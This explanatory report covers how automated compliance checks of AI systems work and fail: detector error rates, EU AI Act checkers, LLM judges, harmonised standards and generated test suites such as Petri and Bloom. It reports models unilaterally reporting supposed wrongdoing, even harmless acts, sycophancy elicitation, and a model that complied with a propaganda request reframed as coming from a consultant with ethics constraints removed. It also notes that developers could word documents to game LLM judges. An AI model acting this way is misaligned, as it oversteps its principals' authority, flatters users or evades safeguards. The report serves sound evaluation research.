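# Whether automated compliance checks of AI systems catch the harms that matter to users

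## What an automated compliance check does and how it can fail

An automated compliance check relies mainly on software to decide whether an AI system meets a stated rule. The rule may come from a law such as the EU AI Act, an industry standard or a company's own policy. The software may score a questionnaire about how a company built its system, send the system thousands of test questions and grade the replies, or run a statistical test on the system's past decisions about people. Such rules commonly cover discrimination, meaning worse treatment of some groups than of others; harmful output, such as threats or dangerous advice; and intellectual property, where a system reproduces text, images or code that belongs to someone else.

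Companies turn to software because human review struggles to keep up. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, point out that an AI product may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and its developers change it constantly. By the time a team of experts finishes an assessment, the system has probably changed. Manual work is also expensive. Marino and Lane cite estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's cost, and as much as €400,000 for some types of system. A program can rerun the same check after every change and apply the same criteria each time. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, gives scale and consistency as the main advantages. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,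 from the US standards agency, adds that automated tests help most where time, expertise or money is short.

Few testers rely on software alone. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore-led pilot in which specialist firms tested 17 real applications. They used a language model to grade outputs in 14 cases and human reviewers in 13, often to calibrate the automated scores. Volume and cost are good reasons to automate. Marino and Lane also expect software to produce better compliance than people do by removing human error, but whether it does depends on how many errors the software itself makes.

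### One check from start to finish

Suppose a retailer wants to put a customer-service chatbot on its website. It first needs a rule to check the chatbot against, say, that the chatbot must not give customers harmful content or advice. The choice of rule largely determines which failures the check can catch. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, includes an example in which a customer asks a retail chatbot about returning a television and the chatbot answers that the limit is 21 days, with conditions. If the chatbot promised 60 days instead, the customer could lose the price of the television, but a check for harmful content alone would pass the answer.

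Software cannot observe harm to a customer, so the retailer also needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. A common proxy is the share of replies that break a written content policy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses the term "proxy–target divergence" for cases where a proxy improves while the thing it represents stagnates, worsens or remains uncertain. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question never breaks the content policy, but it is useless. Testers of Changi Airport's chatbot in the AI Verify Foundation pilot therefore also counted the questions it wrongly refused.

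The next part of a check is the set of test inputs. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600. The AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association, uses 12,000 private prompts in its official test. Coverage matters more than the number of questions, because a large set of similar questions adds little. Coverage is the share of relevant harms, users and situations that the tests reach. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance. In AILuminate's safety test, each conversation is one prompt and one graded reply, so the test cannot detect harm that builds up over a long exchange.

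The chatbot's language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run may miss a bad reply that the next would produce. IMDA advises running the test repeatedly and recording the worst score as well as the average. The retailer also has to test the version that customers will use, including its filters.

A detector then labels each reply as violating or acceptable. It may be a list of forbidden words, which misses odd spellings and paraphrases, or a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written policy. It may also be an LLM judge, a general language model with a grading rubric in its prompt. IMDA warns that such judges can be inconsistent from run to run and may favour longer answers. AILuminate combines several models that MLCommons fine-tuned on replies labelled by three human raters each. Even so, *AILUMINATE*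 (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that detector error is the largest source of uncertainty in the final score.

The program adds up the labels and reports a percentage, which doesn't show how bad each failed reply was. A rude answer counts as much as one that tells a customer to mix bleach with ammonia. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity.

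The last step is to compare the chatbot's score with a threshold, which gives the retailer a pass or a fail. Litmus's default threshold is 95% safe replies, so a chatbot tested on 1,600 prompts can give 80 unsafe replies and still pass. IMDA allows this margin because most users are benign and no application may be able to withstand every inventive attack. A single failure on the most serious topics still calls for investigation, whatever the overall score. No formula gives the right threshold, and the AI Verify Foundation notes that a clinic tolerates less error than a customer-service desk. IMDA wants organisations to set the threshold before they test, so that they cannot choose a convenient one afterwards.

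### Where the steps change with the harm

Grading replies one at a time works well for harmful output, because a reader can often recognise a threat or a dangerous instruction from the text. Discrimination rarely shows in a single output. A rejection letter reads the same whether or not the system treats women worse, so the check has to compare groups. In the AI Verify Foundation pilot, testers of a hiring tool computed impact ratios by sex and race. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Testers can also change only one attribute of an application and see whether the decision changes.

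The calculation is easy, but choosing the groups, data and standard of fairness is difficult. IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for bias because each use has its own definition of fairness. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) found that fairness is among the areas with the most developed automated methods, but concluded that a person must still decide what is fair in a given use.

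An automated check for intellectual property violations must compare the output with protected works, so it can find a copied paragraph only if it has the original. Even a match does not prove that the copying is unlawful, since the user may hold a licence or the law may permit the use. Ghosh and colleagues include intellectual property among AILuminate's 12 hazard categories, alongside hate and violent crime, but leave out bias.

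### How often the detector is wrong

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real violations a detector flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable cases it leaves unflagged. Take a chatbot that has produced 100,000 replies, 1% of them harmful, and a detector with 90% recall and 95% specificity.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
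| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The detector misses 100 harmful replies. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. Someone who reads the flagged replies will find more than five false alarms for every harmful reply. Neither recall nor specificity looks bad here. Precision is low because harmful replies are rare, so a small error rate on 99,000 acceptable replies produces more flags than a high success rate on 1,000 harmful ones.

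The raw count of flagged replies is also misleading. It puts the harmful share at 5.85%, nearly six times the true figure, so this chatbot would fail a check that requires 95% of replies to be acceptable, even though 99% are. A detector that misses many harmful replies can pass a much worse chatbot. If 8% of replies are harmful and the detector has a recall of 50% and a specificity of 99.5%, it flags about 4.5% of replies and the chatbot passes. Testers can correct these counts if they collect human labels for a sample of replies.

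Many serious harms are far rarer than 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, the precision of the detector in the table would fall below 1%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false alarms to improve recall, and warns that small differences in measurement can change its reported numbers.

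Which error matters more depends on who bears it. A false alarm costs the company a review or a needless repair, while a miss may reach a customer. Marino and Lane treat a wrong finding of compliance as the costlier mistake. (They call it a false positive, because "positive" in their usage means compliant.)

All these measures assume that somebody knows the correct label. For harm, that usually means human raters, and raters disagree. OpenAI reports that clinicians who judged replies to users in distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Such percentages are hard to read on their own, because two raters who each mark 90% of replies acceptable at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of chance-corrected agreement, takes this into account:

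kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to incomplete labels. The detector in the table agrees with the true labels on 94.95% of replies, but chance alone would give 93.27%, so its kappa is only 0.25. A program that never flagged anything would agree on 99% of replies and have a kappa of 0. Even a high kappa shows only consistency, and raters who follow the same bad policy can agree perfectly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes consistency from construct validity, which is whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure.

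### Ranking, estimating and certifying

A buyer may want to know which of two chatbots is safer. A regulator may want to know how often one of them harms its users, and a company's lawyer may want assurance that a particular harm never happens. Answering the regulator requires more evidence than answering the buyer, and assuring the lawyer requires the most.

Ranking systems requires the least accuracy from a check, because an error common to both systems partly cancels out. AILuminate relies on this cancellation. For all but its top grade, it divides a system's rate of violating replies by a reference system's rate, and a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good". Ghosh and colleagues designed their detector to miss as few violations as possible, and they acknowledge that it flags too many acceptable replies. They argue that the reference system's score carries the same bias, so the bias affects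 the grades much less.

That preserves the order of the systems better than the size of the gap between them. With the detector in the table, a system with 2% harmful replies has a flagged rate of 6.7%, against 5.85% for a system with 1%. The order is right, but the worse system's flagged rate is only 1.15 times as high even though it gives harmful replies twice as often, and it would still earn "Good" if the better system were the reference. The order can also be wrong if the detector treats the systems differently. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the worse system's acceptable replies instead of 5%, perhaps because that system writes more blandly, the worse system's flagged rate would be 4.7% and it would rank ahead of the better one.

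To be compared, systems must also be given the same test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. California required companies to report disengagements, which occur when a test car drops out of automated driving. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a low count might reflect a safe system or easy driving conditions. The reports served their purpose as records of testing, but could not by themselves be used to rank the systems.

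To estimate how often harm occurs, testers need to know the detector's error rates and what real users ask. Test prompts seldom reflect real use, since designers usually write them to provoke failures. Yu and colleagues propose a rough adjustment, which multiplies the share of prompts in a category that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real chat logs. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hate and toxicity prompts. The adjusted estimates of exposure were about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the method counts every reply that is not a refusal as a failure and assumes that users phrase their requests much as the testers did.

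Showing that a system never produces harmful output is very hard. If a test of *n* independent replies finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 12,000 prompts with no harmful reply, the rate could therefore still be as high as one in 4,000, and even that assumes that the detector misses nothing and the prompts resemble real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which a harmful output appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of those probabilities to as many as 1,000 times more queries. This can warn a developer of future failures, but a very low forecast doesn't prove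 that the rate is zero. IMDA sets the threshold at zero failures for illegal content such as terrorist material, but says that an application that meets it may still produce such content in edge cases.

A company can easily mistake a pass for a certificate, as some builders of compliance tools acknowledge. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which presents a program for finding and repairing gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, warns of "over-reliance and false assurance" and asks for expert review of the program's recommendations. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), which examined 12 public tools, raises the same concern and adds that early errors can spread, because a wrong risk label affects what developers document and which safeguards managers pay for. People have less reason to read a system's replies after a pass than after a failure, so a mistaken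 pass can go unnoticed for a long time.

Automation also affects which harms evaluators test for. NAAIMES cautions that deciding to automate pulls evaluators towards what a machine can score, and so towards proxies. The retailer can buy a ready-made detector for hate speech, whereas a test for wrong refund promises requires someone to write out the shop's policy, including its exceptions, and keep it current. NAAIMES advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading, and to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

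## How a legal duty becomes something a program can check

A shop can word its own refund policy so that a program can apply it. Legislators, however, write for inspectors and courts, and they often leave important terms open so that a law will fit systems nobody has built yet. Few rules are as specific as New York City's on hiring tools, which name the ratio an auditor must calculate.

A ban that took effect in the European Union on 2 December 2026 shows the difficulty of turning a legal duty into an automated check. The European Parliament and Council added the ban to the EU AI Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It forbids companies to market AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers any other system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images, unless its provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.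 Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

A program can check compliance with this duty in three ways. It can give the provider a questionnaire about its safeguards and compute a verdict from the answers. It can use a language model to assess the safeguards described in the provider's technical documentation. Or it can send the system thousands of requests for forbidden images and count how many succeed. The first two methods rely on what the provider writes, while the third tests the system itself. But someone still has to decide how many successful requests are too many, because the regulation doesn't give a number.

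### Which duties apply, and when

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans some practices and places strict duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. The main requirement for an ordinary chatbot is openness with users, and a spam filter has few requirements. General-purpose models, the large models on which many products run, have separate rules. Duties also depend on whether a company is a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, or a deployer, which uses it.

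Articles 9 to 15 set out most of what a provider of a high-risk system must do. They cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, and guides that predate the July 2026 regulation still give that date. The regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

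The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years before the rules apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

### Questionnaires

Most automated checkers for the AI Act are questionnaires. The user's answers determine which questions come next and, at the end, the AI system's risk category and list of duties. A retailer with a customer-service chatbot would answer that it operates in the EU and that the chatbot does nothing on the list of banned practices, serves no high-risk purpose and talks to people. The program would correctly report that the retailer mainly faces transparency duties, such as making sure customers know they are dealing with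 an AI system. But this would not help a customer to whom the chatbot has promised a 60-day refund that the shop doesn't offer, because the questionnaire includes no questions about what the chatbot tells people.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* is the first systematic examination of these tools. The researchers found 45 candidates through Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store for custom chatbots. They kept 12 that were public, reasonably popular, based on the final text of the Act and able to assess a system. Eight are questionnaires, including one from the European Commission. Two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as documentation or test results. The best-known questionnaire, from a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

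The researchers wrote six scenarios, one for each branch of the Act: emotion recognition at work (which the Act bans), CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter, and a research-only model that falls outside the Act. They entered each scenario into the eight questionnaires and collected the 48 resulting reports. They also recorded which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 tools dealt with.

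| Subject | Article | Tools covering it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 5 | 10 |
| High-risk classification | 6 | 10 |
| Transparency towards users | 50 | 9 |
| General duties of providers | 16 | 6 |
| Data governance | 10 | 5 |
| Human oversight | 14 | 5 |
| Record-keeping | 12 | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | 4 |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | 27 | 3 |

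Only one of the eight questionnaires covered any of Articles 9 to 15, and none covered Article 15, even though a tool can cover an article without assessing it in any depth. A few multiple-choice questions can establish that a company screens CVs, but a checker would need the training data, or at least evidence about them, to find out whether they leave out older applicants. Questionnaires are therefore much better for determining which rules apply to a company than whether its system follows them. Determining which rules apply is the stated aim of some tools, including those that offer only a risk category.

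A checker can put a system in the wrong risk category. One questionnaire treats every system that does "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, but the Act's ban covers only remote identification in public places for law enforcement. A private company that uses such a system for another purpose would have to answer inaccurately to avoid the prohibited category. Given the same prompt, one chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker correctly changed its verdict from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected, but it might also change a correct verdict if a user objected.

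These cases show how the tools go wrong, but not how often, because the researchers did not establish a correct legal answer for every report. In all three, the tool was too strict, which mainly hurts the company. A verdict that is too lenient is a greater risk to the people affected by a system, and a company can get one by leaving out a fact. The researchers saw no tool that checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion from them.

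The reports were often hard to act on. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that determined the user's role, even though providers and deployers have different duties. In the average report, 65% of sentences contained hedging. Comparable counts for scientific texts run from about 13% to 23%, though hedging is more justified in a legal report. Reports on the spam filter contained hedging in 73% of sentences, compared with 49% for CV screening, even though official guidance gives spam filters as an example of minimal risk. The researchers suggest that a report should give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the answer.

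A questionnaire also reflects the law at the time somebody wrote it. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The July 2026 regulation requires them only to take measures to support AI literacy. Half of the 12 tools covered Article 4, so their developers have had to revise that part, along with any dates for high-risk duties.

*ComplianceAtlas* analyses the written answers to a questionnaire and the evidence attached to them. Its program first applies fixed rules. It searches for wording that suggests a control is missing or exists, and it discounts a "yes" if the attached note says the feature is on the "roadmap". For logs, it compares the stated storage period with the Act's minimum of six months. If no rule applies and the answer is ambiguous, a language model chooses from a fixed list of possible gaps.

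The researchers tried the program on 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. Its published recall and precision imply that it found 32 of them and raised eight false alarms. GPT-4o, given descriptions of the gaps and a few examples in its prompt, found 24 and raised 29 false alarms. GPT-4o always identified the right area, such as accuracy or logging, but often named the wrong fault within it. Another step in the program deletes a flagged gap if a different answer shows that the control is in place. In early trials this step cut false alarms from 69% to 12%, but at aggressive settings it also deleted real gaps, which lowered recall from 100% to 71%.

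The figures are only a first indication, because they come from 41 answers with no formal measure of how far the two experts agreed. They also describe how well the program finds gaps that companies have disclosed. A company that claims to keep its logs for a year will pass the storage rule even if it deletes them every week.

### Language models that read the documentation

Technical documentation contains much more information than a questionnaire does. The provider of a high-risk system has to describe the system's design, data, testing and risk controls, and an assessor can look for weaknesses that no multiple-choice question would reveal. Because reading the documentation takes a person with both legal and technical knowledge, researchers have tried using language models instead.

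Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the idea in *AIReg-Bench*. They found almost no public documentation written for the AI Act, so they used GPT-4.1 mini to generate it. The model first generated descriptions of fictional AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including exam proctoring, dismissing staff and dispatching emergency services. For each use and each of five articles of the Act, it then wrote instructions for whether and how the system should violate the article, followed by a matching excerpt of documentation. The instructions called for compliance in a third of the 120 excerpts and a violation in the rest.

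The raters were six people with legal training, including students, graduates and qualified lawyers. Three raters read each excerpt and scored the probability that the system complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also scored how realistic the excerpt was, with a median of 4 out of 5.

Agreement between raters on the compliance scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one of whom scored low and the other high. Excluding them would have raised alpha to 0.786, but the researchers kept them to avoid choosing raters after seeing the results. Three raters gave one excerpt about risk management in credit scoring scores of 1, 5 and 5. They had little guidance for resolving such disagreements because no court had yet interpreted the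 Act and its technical standards were unfinished.

The researchers then gave ten language models the same excerpts and nearly the same instructions, and compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference receives a sixteenth of the penalty for a four-point difference.

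| Model | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the human median |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of the raters' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was more lenient than the raters. It scored compliance above their median in 54.2% of cases and below it in only 1.7%, so a company that relied on it would be reassured far too often. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" made it less lenient, but its scores then matched the raters' less well on every other measure.

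All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well come closer to the human median. That would not show that they are as good as lawyers. A model's kappa is measured against the median of three scores, which is steadier than any one rater's score, so it is not comparable to the raters' alpha among themselves. Scoring within one point of the median also means less if the check has to end in a pass or a fail. If 4 counts as a pass, a model that gives a 4 where the median is 3 passes a system that the raters would have failed.

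The larger problem is that the systems in these documents do not exist, so nobody could run the hiring tool and find out whether it treated older applicants worse. The raters and the models judged the same text, and high agreement shows only that they read it in similar ways. A third of the excerpts were meant to be compliant, yet 43% of the human scores were a 4 or a 5, so some planted violations were either missing from the text or overlooked by the raters.

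A real system's documentation could be wrong. A provider may describe a test that it never ran or a monitoring process that its staff ignore, and a model that reads only the description cannot detect this. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could also word their documents to get a favorable judgment from the model. Compliance professionals told them in interviews that a real assessment often involves a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. An assessor can ask for the test results during that exchange, whereas the model in the benchmark reads a single excerpt once.

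Automated checks did worse on documentation of real software in an earlier and much smaller experiment. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, drafted documents for two open-source IBM systems, one for credit assessment and one for estimating medical expenses, and compared automated assessments with those of three legal experts. On their own, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 did poorly, especially on longer documents. The program split a long text into pieces, had ChatGPT score each piece from 1 to 5 on every legal question, and kept the highest score, so one reassuring paragraph could outweigh a contradiction elsewhere. A second tool, DoXpert, first searched for the paragraphs that answered each question, and its scores correlated moderately with the experts' judgements. The models are much older than those in *AIReg-Bench*, so the comparison does not prove that real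 documents are harder, but it suggests that good results on short, invented excerpts need to be confirmed on full-length documents.

### Benchmark scores

COMPL-AI, an open-source tool from academic researchers, tests a language model directly. Its developers restated principles from the AI Act as technical requirements and matched each requirement with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. For example, the requirement "cyberattack resilience" represents parts of Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, and Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The tool converts the model's benchmark results into a score for each requirement.

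Testing a model provides better evidence than a company's description of itself, because the model has to perform a task. Other tools produce similar-looking scores that are weaker evidence. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* describes two tools whose scores may come from the user's own answers or from a search for missing items in the documentation. A system can score well on either without passing any performance test.

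Turning a benchmark score into a legal verdict takes several more steps. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but does not specify whether resisting 90% of the attacks in a benchmark is enough. The attacks that succeed may also all be of one kind, which an attacker could use every time.

COMPL-AI scores the model, but the high-risk duties apply to the complete system that a company puts on the market, including any filters the company has added. It does not cover Article 5 or Article 6, so the user must work out separately whether a system is banned or high-risk. It can score only risks that have a benchmark.

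Some duties concern people as much as software. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its decisions and stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing this. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has attended training. In an experiment, testers can have overseers monitor the system for a set time, include some bad decisions and count how many the overseers catch.

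The checklist is cheap and easy to automate, but a company can pass it even when its oversight doesn't work. An overseer who has learned about over-reliance in a training course may still approve 200 rejections in an afternoon without reading them. The experiment would expose this, but it needs specialists to design it, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat it after changes in software or staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding an experiment where the checklist's results are unclear. That saves money, but a company with a stop button and a training certificate can easily get a clear pass on the checklist, and the experiment would then never be run.

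### Standards and the presumption of conformity

If no one specifies what "appropriate" or "effective" means, every checker has to supply its own interpretation. To address this, the EU has standards bodies write detailed technical requirements. For a standard to become a harmonised standard with legal effect, the European Commission must first request it, and two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, then draft it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials attend the meetings but take no part in the drafting. The Commission then reviews the finished text against the Act and, if it fits, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

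From then on, a company that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies states that the presumption extends only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so a company that follows a standard on logging gains no presumption about bias.

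A good standard would greatly help automated checks. A program can confirm that each log entry contains the fields that a standard lists, but without such a list it cannot determine whether record-keeping is adequate. However, the standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and it counts one harmonised standard so far.

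That standard is EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures a company uses to organise and control its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, it gained its legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. An auditor can use the standard to ask whether a company has a procedure for testing its hiring tool. How often the tool may wrongly reject people is left to other standards, which CEN and CENELEC have not yet finished.

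Providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It points them to a code of practice. They can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the July 2026 regulation confirms that the code gives no presumption of conformity.

The European Ombudsman has also criticised the drafting process, calling on 27 November 2026 for more openness about how the standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because the drafters settle questions that the law leaves open. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies, makes this point about discrimination. Article 10 of the Act tells providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and to prevent and reduce it, but leaves much of the technical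 detail to standards.

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the draft standard that will supply this detail, prEN 18283, as under development. The German standards body DIN says in *Artificial Intelligence* that the standard covers bias in data and bias resulting from an algorithm's design, and that it includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

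That wording gives the companies that build and use a system a say in which biases count. This is practical, because a program can test for a bias only after somebody has specified it. An employer might specify that its hiring tool must not favour men over women, and a program could then compare the tool's results for the two groups every night. But if nobody specified anything about applicants with a gap in their employment history, many of whom have been ill or have cared for children, the program would report no problem even if the tool rejected them.

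## What generated test suites cover and leave out

A company that tests a chatbot has the same problem as the employer with the hiring tool. Customers will ask questions that nobody at the company thought of, and a failure that no test triggers cannot affect the score. Writing thousands of varied questions by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use programs to write them. These programs can produce as many questions as their operators will pay for, but what the questions cover depends on the templates, lists of harms and language models the programs use.

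### How programs write tests

The simplest method uses a template, a sentence with blanks. A retailer could write "Can I return a [product] after [number] days?", list 20 products and ten periods, and have a program produce 200 questions, each with a known correct answer. HateCheck, a test of hate-speech classifiers, uses templates. They also suit discrimination tests in which two job applications must differ only in the applicant's sex. But all 200 of the retailer's questions have the same grammatical form, so none resembles a message like "telly packed in, want my money back". The suite also leaves out any topic for which nobody wrote a template.

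A language model can supply more variety. The tester gives it a list of harms and asks for test cases on each, often specifying the kind of user or style of writing. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used this approach to have language models write evaluations of other language models. Yu and colleagues count that work as one of only two among their 210 benchmarks that looked for entirely unforeseen failures, such as larger models doing worse than smaller ones and groups of models copying one another.

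*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests from 1,188 test questions in 19 public benchmarks. A language model, Hermes 4 70B, paraphrased the questions and switched them between formal and casual language. It also placed each request in an invented workplace, with instructions for the AI system, background documents and a message from a user. One request was for an AI system that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, refused the original request but complied when it came from a supposed strategist at a political consulting firm.

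With these methods, most of the questions exist before the test begins. An auditing agent, a language model that conducts the test, can choose each question after reading the last reply. Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher gives it a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current documentation for the tool, includes an example seed about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) towards someone in a manic episode. From the seed, the agent invents the user, writes the tested model's instructions and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. It also makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. If the model resists, the agent can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. An LLM judge then scores the conversation on up to 38 qualities, including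 sycophancy.

Petri explores many behaviours, whereas Bloom, a second Anthropic tool, measures one behaviour in depth. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe its four stages:

1. An agent reads a description of the behaviour, with any example conversations, and works out what to measure.
2. It invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the tested model, until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
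4. An LLM judge scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Because the agent is trying to provoke the behaviour, this rate does not measure how often ordinary users will encounter it. Petri's absolute scores are also limited. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026), an update that expanded the set of seeds to 181, explains that they depend on how many seeds could provoke a behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". Both tools are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating harm.

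Anthropic has since combined Petri with Bloom. It also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, so that Petri would be independent of any AI developer.

### How people have checked the tests

A generated question is useful only if it still tests for the intended harm. In a study by Emmerson and colleagues, one person compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% preserved the harm. Only half of the paraphrased requests for harmful manipulation did, though that figure is very imprecise because it rests on one person's judgement of eight pairs. The published examples show how the meaning can shift. When Hermes changed the style of the propaganda request, "gender-based propaganda" became "misogynistic information campaigns", which a model may more easily recognise and refuse. The workplace version included an invented instruction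 for the AI system to operate "without external compliance or ethical constraints". Llama 4 Maverick may have complied because of that instruction rather than the realistic setting.

Simulated tools can also produce failures that would not happen with real ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolEmu, an earlier system that uses GPT-4 to simulate the software an AI agent operates. This cut the time for a test from about eight hours to 15 minutes. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures it found as real-world risks, so nearly a third were false alarms.

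Gupta and colleagues compared Bloom's scores with their own labels for 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means both ranked the conversations in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying these models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

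In another experiment, researchers secretly instructed a model to behave oddly, for example by flattering users or defending inanimate objects. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of ten quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, and in the conversations the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour a researcher has described to it, but the experiment did not test whether it can detect one that nobody has described.

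With Petri, people read the conversations that the judge scores as most concerning. Through this reading, Anthropic's researchers noticed that models sometimes tried to report wrongdoing at fictional companies. They then varied the scenarios and found that some models reported even harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. But reading flagged conversations reveals only the judge's false alarms, not the concerning conversations it missed. Estimating its recall, the share of concerning conversations it flags, would also require reading a sample of the conversations it did not flag.

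### What popular benchmarks leave out

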